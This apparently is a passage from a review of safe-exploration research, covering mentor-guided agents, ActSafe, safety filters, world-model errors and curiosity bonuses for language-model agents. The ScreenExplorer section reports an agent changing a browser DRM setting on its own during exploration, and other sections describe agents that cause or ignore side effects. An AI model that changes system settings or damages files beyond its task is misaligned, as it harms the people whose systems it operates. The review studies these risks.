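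Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the problem with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No agent can guarantee a good result if it can learn only by trying them, so it needs information from another source.

### Handing exploration to a mentor

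In the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen argued that exploration isn't safe and that a person or another trusted entity should do it for the agent. He and his colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee assigns probabilities to the environments it might be in and the policies its mentor might be following. When the mentor isn't exploring for it, Mentee maximises expected task reward under these beliefs.

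Mentee hands over control with a probability that is a weighted average, over possible lengths m of a period of mentoring, of

min(1, η × expected information gain / m),

where η sets how readily it asks. Its starting beliefs contain only a finite amount of uncertainty, so there is only a finite amount to learn, which is why it eventually almost stops asking. By then the agent predicts the results of following its mentor accurately. If its own policy kept earning less, it would notice and switch.

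Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Other cells gave a reward of 1 three times out of four. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps.

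Mentee can still fall into a trap while pursuing reward, because its beliefs may be wrong about a situation the mentor never showed it. Its guarantee also compares only rewards, and a mentor who always steps carefully past the vase earns the robot the same task reward as one who breaks it. If the robot later expects the same reward whether or not it breaks the vase, Mentee's rule gives it no reason to copy the mentor's care.

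*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a related agent that does better on this point. The agent considers just enough of its most probable world models to cover a set share of its beliefs, such as 95%, and plans for the worst of them. Its designers can make it pessimistic enough that, with a probability as high as they like, it never causes a given kind of event unless the mentor has already caused one. They don't have to describe the event in advance, so this also applies to breakages they never thought of.

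The reasoning is similar to the earlier proof. Everything the robot has seen is consistent with a world in which the first broken vase ends all reward. A sufficiently pessimistic robot therefore avoids breaking the vase, without learning what would really happen. This protection no longer holds if the mentor breaks a vase. The calculations are also intractable in general, so this is a model of cautious behaviour, not a practical program.

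Both agents let the mentor act instead of asking the mentor to approve their actions. Cohen and Hutter explain that a mentor might fail to recognise a complicated series of actions as dangerous when an agent attempts it, even though the mentor might never stumble into it themselves.

### Learning about harm without causing it

Developers usually train agents in simulators when the real machines are expensive to break. A drone cannot crash thousands of times in the real world, and a medical system cannot test dangerous treatments on patients. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a major reason for training in simulation. Loxley's agent also used simulated runs to find its traps, and its policy correctly identified every action that led into one.

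An agent trained in a simulator can learn only about the harms that the simulator's makers included, and they may have modelled those slightly wrong. *SPiDR* (2025) shows that a policy can keep harm within a safety limit on average across many randomly varied simulators and still exceed that limit on the real system. How much more harm it can do on the real system depends on the policy and on the mismatch between the simulators and reality, so the method leaves a margin for that mismatch. If the vases in a simulated corridor never break, varying the floor's friction wouldn't reveal that real vases do.

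Resets let an agent learn from harmful actions by undoing the harm. The tabular agent in the lava grid could learn from many deaths only because each one returned it to the start. Laboratory training can work the same way, but Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will meet new situations after they leave the laboratory. A reset may also return a robot to its starting state without repairing what it damaged.

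Demonstrations can replace trial and error, as they did for Mentee. But a careful mentor provides few examples of accidents, so the agent may learn what to do without learning what would go wrong if it acted differently. To predict that something will break, it needs records of things breaking or a way to generalize to cases it hasn't seen.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, combined a mentor with such a way. They assume that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If x and x′ describe two situations, using the mentor's action for x′ in x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most

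L × (distance between x and x′),

for some constant L. With L = 2 and two vases that differ by 0.01, advice about one is at most 0.02 less safe for the other. The agent asks for help when nothing similar enough is in its memory.

Even with this assumption, they proved that in general an agent is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking the mentor for help at a steady rate. If the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard sense, the agent can do almost as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. The 2025 paper extended this to agents that also have to earn reward, in unbounded environments without resets.

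However, the agent may need to ask many questions. If n numbers describe a situation, the bound on questions over T steps grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when n = 1 and about 530,000 when n = 10. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, so a real robot would need a much shorter description that still captures what makes situations dangerous.

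Agents can also learn about worse harms from milder ones. Cohen and colleagues compare this with childhood, when parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough for mistakes: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." In *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), a robot whose movements sometimes fail similarly starts in an area known to be safe and uses sensor readings of a safety function to guide it further out.

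The tabular agent in the lava grid had no such help, because it learned about each tile separately. It learned nothing about ice beside the lava from sliding a hundred times on ice in the middle of the grid. An agent that recognised both as ice could learn on the safe tiles that one slide in ten goes sideways. If it also knew from one death, its own or another agent's, that lava is fatal, it could predict a 10% risk beside the lava before going there. That prediction would be too low if ice near lava were more slippery, for example because it was melting.

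## ActSafe and exploration under a safety constraint

Most of the curious agents so far learned about harm by causing it. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) gives the best evidence that this isn't always necessary. Its method sends an agent towards situations where its world model is most uncertain, as Plan2Explore does, but rules out any policy that would cause too much damage under at least one plausible version of the model.

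### Curiosity inside a limit

ActSafe needs a cost function as well as a task reward. The designers might set a cost of 1 for each collision, for example, and a limit d on the average total cost per episode. The agent's eventual goal is to

maximise J_r(π, f*) subject to J_c(π, f*) ≤ d,

where f* stands for the real dynamics of the environment, and J_r and J_c are the expected total task reward and the expected total cost of policy π.

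The agent does not know f*. It fits a model that gives each prediction an error bar σ for its reducible uncertainty, and it counts a model as plausible if it stays within a certain multiple of these error bars. If Q is the set of plausible models, the agent explores with the policy that solves

maximise over π and over f in Q: the expected sum of σ(s, a) along the path,

subject to: J_c(π, f′) ≤ d for every f′ in Q.

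Uncertainty about a policy therefore makes it more attractive, because the agent can learn more from it, but also more likely to fail the safety check. As the agent collects data and its uncertainty shrinks, more policies pass. After a fixed number of episodes, the agent replaces the exploration bonus with the task reward and keeps the safety constraint.

Suppose the corridor robot can vary the force of its step from 0 (careful) to 1 (ordinary). A step of force u tilts the vase by 30u degrees, and the vase falls if it tilts by more than 20. The cost is the number of degrees beyond 20, and the limit on the cost is zero. After some gentle steps, the robot predicts a tilt of 12 ± 4 degrees at force 0.4. The worst case is 16 degrees, so it may try that step, and the result narrows its other predictions. It might then predict 18 ± 3 degrees at force 0.6, which is too risky because the worst case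 is 21, and 30 ± 8 degrees at force 1. The robot has now learned, without toppling the vase, that an ordinary step would topple it, because every plausible model predicts a tilt of at least 22 degrees.

The robot needs the gentler steps to learn from. If it has only the original two steps, the chance of an ordinary step breaking the vase might range from 10% to 90% across its plausible models. With a limit of 5%, it may never take that step, so the vase survives but the robot doesn't learn what the step would have done to it.

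### The guarantee and its assumptions

Yarden As and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the real expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. After enough episodes, the agent also finds a policy whose task reward is within ε of the best it could reach by safely expanding from its starting point. The number of episodes in their bound grows at least as fast as the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by at least 64.

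The proof makes these assumptions:

- The designers know the cost function.
- The agent starts with at least one policy that is within the limit.
- The dynamics and the cost change smoothly with the state and the action.
- Random disturbances are Gaussian and always of the same size.
- The dynamics belong to a known class of functions, which ensures that the set of plausible models very probably contains the real one.

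Smoothness describes a tilting vase better than a shattering one. As and colleagues suggest that the starting policy could come from a simulator or demonstrations. The corridor robot's starting policy could be to take only careful steps, but someone would have to know that careful steps are safe.

### Pendulums, carts and camera images

The experiments that most closely tested the theory used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives error bars with its predictions. The agent had to explore how a pendulum moves without spinning it above a set speed and, in a second task, how a pole attached to a cart moves while keeping the cart near the centre. After ten episodes, the agent used its model to plan how to swing the pendulum or the pole upright.

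ActSafe incurred no safety cost while exploring. A version that planned with the average prediction and ignored the uncertainty did, as did OPAX, a curious agent with no safety constraint. ActSafe ended with a somewhat lower task reward than either.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of Dreamer-style world models. They approximated the pessimistic check by adding λ times the ensemble's disagreement to the cost, with λ set by hand, so the proof no longer strictly applies. Every agent also spent its first 200,000 steps, 4% of the total, collecting data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour.

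The tasks came from Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems with hazards. The limit was an average safety cost of 25 per 1,000 steps. ActSafe broke the limit much less than three other agents designed for safety. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, the best of them, but its safety cost was much lower.

To see what the bonus contributed, As and colleagues compared ActSafe with a version that sought only the task reward, in three tasks where that reward was rare. ActSafe did substantially better in all three and exceeded the limit only once. In a cart-and-pole task with rare rewards, agents that acted at random or pursued only the task reward learned nothing useful. The bonus helped agents learn their tasks under a constraint, but the experiments did not measure whether it also improved predictions of harm.

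The constraint can make exploration faster. On the same cart-and-pole task, ActSafe explored enough to find the reward in a million steps. OPAX had not done so after a million steps, but had after 1.25 million. ActSafe was probably faster because it did not spend time in unsafe regions, where there was no reward.

### Taking the cost away

ActSafe's predictions of harm affect its choices because the designers included that harm in the cost function. Suppose they set the cost of a falling vase to zero and leave the model, data and bonus unchanged. The robot still predicts that an ordinary step tilts the vase by about 30 degrees, but the constraint becomes 0 ≤ d, which every policy satisfies. While exploring, the robot has a reason to take the ordinary step, because its error bar is widest there. When it delivers parcels, both steps are worth 0.729, as they were for a robot with no information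 about vases.

The version for camera images would behave a little differently, because its constraint still includes λ times the disagreement. This discourages steps with uncertain results even when nothing has a cost. But the disagreement shrinks as the robot learns, so the robot would be careful with the vase only until it had learned that the vase would break.

An agent avoids a harm it foresees only if its objective accounts for that harm or one of its consequences, such as returning to a dull starting point or losing an option.

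### Naming the harm afterwards

Designers do not have to name every harm before exploration starts. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, added a safety constraint to reward-free exploration, where an agent gathers enough data to plan for any later reward. Their agent starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is below the limit τ by at least κ. For each policy π, it calculates a bound U(π) on how wrong its model could be about that policy's total reward or cost. It runs only the baseline until the model is accurate enough for that policy. From then on it may run any policy for which

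estimated cost + U(π) ≤ τ,

and it chooses the one with the largest U.

With high probability, the agent stays within the limit throughout exploration. It can then find a safe and near-optimal policy for any reward and any new constraint, as long as some policy satisfies that constraint by some margin. For example, a robot could explore under a limit on collisions with people. Its designers could add a limit on broken vases afterwards without collecting more data, but no limit would stop the robot from breaking vases while it explored.

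The proof that data collected under one limit is enough for another relies on the limit applying to the expected cost. An agent can run a forbidden policy in a small share of its episodes and the baseline in the rest, and still keep its expected cost low enough. If breaking a vase has a cost of 1 and τ is 0.1, the robot can take the ordinary step in one run out of ten. It would then break about 100 vases in 1,000 runs, which would still count as "zero constraint violation".

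The title's claim of "nearly no additional" data also needs qualifying. The bound on the number of episodes scales with the number of states and actions as it would without a constraint, but it includes a factor of 1/Δ², where the margin Δ is the gap between the limit τ and the lowest cost any policy can achieve. If Δ is 0.1, this factor is 100, and preparing for new constraints with the same margin multiplies the bound by another 100. Since Δ cannot be larger than τ, a limit of one broken vase per 1,000 runs makes the first factor at least a million.

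### How much failure a safety filter needs

A safety filter checks the actions another policy proposes and overrides the dangerous ones. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one on a learned world model. A classifier ℓ gives a negative number to states that show a failure, and the filter learns a value

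V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of the expected V(z′)},

where z is the model's latent state and z′ the next one. A negative value means that the model predicts a failure whatever the robot does. If a proposed action leads to a state with a value below a small threshold, the filter substitutes the safest action it knows.

In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In a recorded failure, the filter detected at step 14 that the red blocks were bound to fall, but they were not fully down until step 28. Over 50 trials, the filter cut the share of trials with a toppled block from 36% to 20%. The unfiltered policy had been trained with a penalty for toppling blocks, so penalising a harm in the reward does not guarantee that the agent avoids it.

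The filter learned about failures from examples. Nakamura and colleagues wanted to stop a real robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag, so they recorded 1,000 runs of random movement, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills, and labelled the failures by hand.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, tested whether a filter could do without such examples. Their filter treats a predicted step as unsafe if an ensemble disagrees too much about it, which is close to the reverse of Plan2Explore's bonus. With a simple simulated car, 1,000 safe runs were enough for it to identify an unsafe region that the car had never entered. A harder task, pulling the middle block out of a stack of three, gave these results over 1,000 starting positions:

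| What the filter treats as unsafe | Failed | Succeeded | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no filter) | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar situations, after training only on successes | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| Known failures | 30% | 68% | 1% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar situations | 20% | 72% | 8% |

Including examples of failure and being cautious about unfamiliar situations each helped, and they worked best together. One reason to include failures is that a model trained without them may predict a harmless outcome where a failure would occur. In one driving example, the training data had no cases of the car entering a danger zone, and the model predicted that the car would jump from the zone to a safe position.

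Curiosity could help collect the missing data. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a large world model on 200 simulated tasks and found that its false predictions were concentrated where it had little data. They used signs of such errors as an exploration bonus. With as few as 50 new runs, the model adapted to environments it had never seen, and the data from these runs was nearly as useful as data collected by people. This is good evidence that curiosity can improve foresight. But their agent chooses the path on which its model is most likely to be wrong, so it would need a safety constraint like ActSafe's near a vase.

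Someone still has to say which outcomes are harmful. *AnySafe* (2025) makes this easier by letting a user specify the constraint with an image while the robot is running. A user could show the robot a picture of a broken vase, but would first have to foresee that the robot might break one.

### Confident and wrong

ActSafe and the filter of Seo and colleagues rely on disagreement to show when a model may be wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found a simple case where this fails. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble disagreed no more inside the zone than outside it, and the car hit an obstacle.

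Their own filter compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. If recent errors are large, it considers a wider range of states around the next prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them. In one simulated test, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. An older filter stepped in only when the vase had tilted too far to recover, while the new one acted in time. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures of the filters they compared. However, 1,286 of the 3,000 runs in the training data were failures. The filter can also respond only to errors that have already appeared, so it has no warning if every prediction is accurate until the step that breaks the vase.

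Disagreement can become less reliable when the model predicts further ahead. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of world model that ActSafe uses for images. When they started it from unfamiliar states and let it predict 50 steps, its predictions tended to drift back towards familiar states. Disagreement then fell even as the predictions became less accurate. The model also overestimated rewards when the familiar states had high rewards. They did not test ActSafe, but the same drift could undermine its safety check. For example, a robot that has mostly seen intact vases might predict a broken one and then, a few steps later, predict that it is intact again.

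### How planners exploit a model's errors

A planner searches for the policy with the highest predicted value, so it tends to find policies whose value the model overestimates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to their values in the real environment. Suppose a robot loses 0.1 reward for breaking a vase and 0.01 for the extra energy a careful step uses. In the real environment, the careful step is worth 0.719 and the ordinary step is worth 0.629. In a model where vases never break, the ordinary step is worth 0.729, so the planner chooses it.

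The paper proves that such reversals are almost unavoidable. In environments with finitely many states and actions, any model that does not rank all policies correctly must reverse some pair, unless all policies have the same value in the model or in the real environment. This holds even among nearly optimal policies. A value-equivalent model that is wrong only about vases avoids such reversals only until the designers add a penalty for breaking vases.

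Small reversals may be harmless, so the paper also limits how large they can be. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let h = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective planning horizon, and let δ now be the largest total variation distance between the real and the predicted outcomes of any action. Rearranging the paper's formula shows that the model and reality cannot disagree about a pair of policies by more than

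ε = h(h − 1) / (h − 1 + 1/δ)

each. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, ε is 0.83 out of a possible total reward of 10. With γ = 0.99, it is 49.7 out of 100. This is a worst case, and many models will do better, but it shows how quickly a small error can grow when an agent plans far ahead.

An error of δ = 0.01 is also enough to hide a rare harm completely. Suppose an ordinary step breaks the vase one time in a hundred, but the model predicts that it never does. If a breakage has a cost of 10, an ordinary step has an average cost of 0.1, ten times that of a careful one. The model predicts a cost of zero for the ordinary step, so the planner chooses it every time. A pessimistic check would prevent this only if at least one of the plausible models included the breakage.

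## Curiosity bonuses in the training of language models

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, which describes many accidents and their causes. An agent built on such a model can therefore predict that vases break without breaking one or earning a curiosity bonus. It can't learn from that text about its particular surroundings, such as whether another program needs the file it is about to delete. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that it is easy to mistake general knowledge from text for knowledge of the agent's surroundings. An exploration bonus could help the agent learn about its surroundings if it led the agent to explore them, but most bonuses for language models reward something else.

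### A bonus for surprising answers

Developers often train language models to reason by giving them problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the reward in this training is sparse because the model gets it only for the final answer, and exploration comes mainly from randomness in the choice of words. The model can settle too early on a few ways of answering.

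Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried to prevent this with two bonuses. (CDE stands for Curiosity-Driven Exploration.) The first is larger for answers that the model was unlikely to write:

B = −(1/T) × Σ log π(o_t | question, earlier tokens),

where the answer has T tokens (words or parts of words), and π is the probability the model gave to each token o_t. B is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. To stop the model from writing nonsense for the bonus, Dai and colleagues cap it:

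total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB),

where r is the task reward and ω, κ and α are settings. Suppose r is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with κ = 2 and α = ω = 1. If B is 0.1 for a confident answer and 0.4 for a surprising one, right answers earn 1.1 and 1.4, and wrong answers earn −0.9 and −0.6. The model gains most from surprising right answers and loses most from confident mistakes.

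The second bonus uses several value estimators, each trained on a different random part of the data. The bonus is the standard deviation of their predictions of the task reward, so it is large where the predictions differ widely. Dai and colleagues proved that this bonus approximates a count-based bonus in a simplified linear setting.

They trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on four maths benchmarks. A perplexity bonus whose weight decreased during training raised average accuracy from 48.2% to 50.6%. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, it raised the share of problems with at least one right answer in 16 attempts from 41.9% to 48.5%. When the bonus's weight stayed constant, average accuracy was 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. With a different learning algorithm, a bonus based on disagreement among 16 value estimates raised average accuracy from 46.5%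 to 48.6%.

These bonuses encourage a model to explore different ways of answering a question, and a maths answer has no side effects. If an agent that types commands received the perplexity bonus, the bonus would depend on how improbable the agent found each command's tokens, not on the command's effects. If the agent deletes a folder with a familiar command and gives each token a probability of 0.9, B is about 0.11. If it lists the folder's contents with an odd command and gives each token a probability of 0.2, B is about 1.61. The harmless command gets the larger bonus here, but a destructive command with the same token probabilities would get the same bonus.

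Disagreement among value estimates could draw an agent towards unfamiliar situations, including one with a broken vase. But the estimates predict only the task reward. In the corridor, that reward is the same with or without the vase, so the estimates would come to agree with training. Plan2Explore's five networks, by contrast, predicted what the camera would show.

### Rare answers and unfamiliar representations

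Other methods count different things as new. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a bonus for final answers that the model has rarely tried. A question may have thousands of possible lines of reasoning but only a few plausible answers, so there is much less to explore. The paper shows that the amount of exploration needed then depends on the number of answers, provided that what the model learns from one line of reasoning carries over to others with the same answer. For an agent, grouping attempts by outcome would be unhelpful if the task alone defined the outcome, because a delivery that broke the vase would count the same as one that spared it.

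*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) looks for novelty in the model's internal state. It describes each answer by a list of numbers h taken from inside the network, and gives a larger bonus if earlier answers represent h poorly. One common measure of this kind, which Dai and colleagues also discuss, is

√(hᵀ Λ⁻¹ h), where Λ = λI + Σ (earlier h)(earlier h)ᵀ.

If h has length 1, λ = 1 and 99 earlier answers all had this same h, the measure is 1/√100 = 0.1. If h points in a direction that no earlier answer used, the measure is 1. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) uses a similar bonus in training, comparing each answer with others to the same prompt, and says the bonus encourages the model to explore diverse regions of "output space".

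The model's internal state may well reflect what it has learned about consequences, so it could represent a plan that deletes a folder differently from one that copies it. This might help a model consider a wider range of plans, but the bonus rewards whichever plan is less familiar, which could be the one that deletes the folder.

Amayuelas and colleagues, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, argue that perplexity bonuses are not a form of curiosity. In their view, a curious agent predicts how its environment will respond, improves those predictions as it acts, chooses actions it expects to learn from, and retains what it learns. A bonus computed from the model's own output measures only how varied that output is. They accept that variety is useful, and their argument is partly about the word "curiosity", but their description of a curious agent also shows what a bonus would need in order to teach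 an agent about side effects.

### Agents that use software

Some bonuses depend on what the environment returns. In *ScreenExplorer*, Niu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to explore a real Linux desktop with a mouse and keyboard. Its reward included how much each action changed the screen and how badly a separate world model predicted the result. These two terms in effect combine RIDE's reward for change with prediction-error curiosity. Over 20 runs of ten steps, the agent averaged 0.51 on a score for the diversity of screens it reached, up from 0.21 before training.

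Agents also got stuck clicking on the first news item or opening video sites, which Niu and colleagues identify as the noisy TV problem. The world model's error fell slightly and then fluctuated at a high level. Niu and colleagues interpret this as sustained curiosity, but the high error also means that the world model did not become a reliable predictor. In any case, the agent did not use the model's predictions to choose actions.

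At one point in training, the agent's stated aim was to enable DRM, a form of copy protection, so that it could watch something in the browser. Niu and colleagues present this as a sensible response to an on-screen warning. The changed browser setting could also be a side effect, and it would affect the reward only through the image and text on the screen. They acknowledge that they did not use operating system information, such as which processes were running. A file that disappeared from a closed folder would not affect the reward.

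In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) took a more cautious approach, penalizing repetition instead of rewarding novelty. Their agent loses 1/40 of the reward for success whenever an observation repeats one from earlier in the run. They tested it in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

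In a controlled comparison on familiar ALFWorld scenes, the penalty reduced repeated observations from 59.3% to 37.0% of steps. The share of actions that were possible in the current situation rose from 68.0% to 82.4%, and the agent found the object it needed in 87.5% of runs, up from 76.6%. This is some evidence that a novelty signal can teach a language-model agent how its environment works. However, the facts it learned helped it finish its tasks. If breaking a vase produced a new message, the agent would avoid the penalty for that step, just as it would by opening a new cupboard.

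Other bonuses reward the use of tools that mostly read information, such as images and documents, so agents can do less damage as they explore. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) uses such a bonus to help a model learn to zoom in on images. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) rewards searches that return useful information. At the best weight, the reward raised performance on question-answering benchmarks by 4.7 percentage points, but at a weight of 0.8 it raised performance by only 0.5 points.

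Niu and colleagues measured diversity, and Dupty and colleagues measured success and wasted actions, but neither group measured side effects. Dai and colleagues tested only maths answers. These studies therefore don't show whether a bonus makes a language-model agent better at predicting unintended damage or more likely to cause it.

Finding information also doesn't help if the agent ignores it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) placed ready-made solutions in the environments of language-model agents. In AppWorld, a set of tasks using simulated apps, gpt-oss-120b found the documentation for the solution in 97.54% of runs but used the solution in only 0.53%. In the same way, an agent could presumably see a note that a file is important and ignore it.

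### Learning to predict the terminal

A language-model agent can also learn about consequences without any bonus. Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, trained agents that type commands into a computer terminal. Ordinary training adjusts the model only through the commands it writes and whether it completes the task. ECHO adds a second loss for predicting the text that the terminal prints in response:

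total loss = reward-based loss + 0.05 × prediction loss.

Shrivastava and colleagues made the kind of comparison that the studies of bonuses lack. They trained the same models with and without the prediction loss, then tested how well they predicted the terminal's responses to another agent's commands. Reward-based training alone barely changed the error, although the agents completed many more tasks. With the added loss, the 14-billion-parameter model's error fell from 0.24 to 0.07 per token on tasks like those in training, so its typical probability for the correct token rose from about 79% to 93%. On the harder benchmark TerminalBench-2.0, the model trained with the added loss solved 10.79% of tasks, while the one trained on reward alone solved 5.17%.

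Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the terminal shows only part of what a command does. The usual command for deleting a file prints nothing if it succeeds. A model can predict this empty output perfectly without representing the loss of the file. Representing the loss improves its predictions only if a later output depends on it, such as a list of files or an error from a program that needed the missing one. The model may therefore learn about side effects that show up during the task, but not about those that someone discovers a week later.

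### What a general agent must have learned

Perhaps a capable agent needs neither a bonus nor a special loss, because pursuing many different goals already forces it to learn how its environment works. The theorem in *General agents contain world models* gives this idea a precise form. It assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states, which the agent observes fully;
- its rules do not change, and the agent has at least two actions;
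- the agent can get from every state to every other;
- the agent can pursue any goal made of up to n steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, and its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices then reveal an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

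The proof recovers the estimate from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose an ordinary step breaks the vase 30% of the time and someone replaces each broken vase. The robot must choose whether to aim for at most k breakages or for more than k, and then take 20 ordinary steps into position 5. A robot that picks the more likely option chooses "more" up to k = 5 and "at most" from k = 6. The switch at 6 out of 20 shows that it has learned a probability of about 0.3.

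This bet involves the vase. A robot that only delivers parcels never faces such a choice, so the theorem doesn't show that the robot has learned anything about breakages. The paper also proves that an agent can perform perfectly on goals that concern only the next state, even if its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities.

Even a general agent can miss rare harm. If a step breaks the vase 1% of the time, a perfect agent with n = 51 can satisfy the theorem with an error of up to 0.02 in that probability, so the agent may treat the vase as unbreakable. Reducing the bound to 0.001 would require goals with about 19,800 steps.

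Like the guarantee for AC-State, the theorem does not cover permanent harm, because of its third assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* removes the need for full observation but keeps that assumption.

The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan, let alone that its objective counts the harm it foresees.

### Breadth of training or a bonus

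Language models' general knowledge about side effects seems better explained by the breadth of their training than by curiosity bonuses. Their training text covers far more kinds of damage than an agent could safely cause, and people ask them to do many different things. Learning what deletes files is useful to an assistant that sometimes has to restore them, but not to one that only adds up spreadsheets.

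The ECHO results count against a stronger version of this view, in which training on many tasks with rewards would be enough. Shrivastava and colleagues trained on 8,770 terminal tasks, yet reward alone hardly improved the models' predictions of terminal output. This does not contradict the theorem, because the agents were far from competent at every goal, and a model's choices can reflect knowledge that doesn't show in its word-by-word predictions. But the results suggest that the training loss still matters a great deal at the levels of competence developers actually reach.

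Breadth and curiosity can also work together. The theorem establishes what a competent agent must have learned, but not where it got the data. In the paper's experiment, with 20 states and five actions, data from random actions was enough to train agents whose choices revealed a fairly accurate model. In a large software system, random commands would miss most of what matters. An agent with a curiosity bonus might find it sooner, though perhaps by damaging the system.

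Amayuelas and colleagues propose tests that could help separate these explanations. In one, the agent predicts the result of an action before taking it, and researchers compare the prediction with what happens. Researchers could ask an agent which files outside its task a command will change, train copies of it with and without a bonus, and then ask each copy the same question. They would also need to count the files each copy damaged during training.
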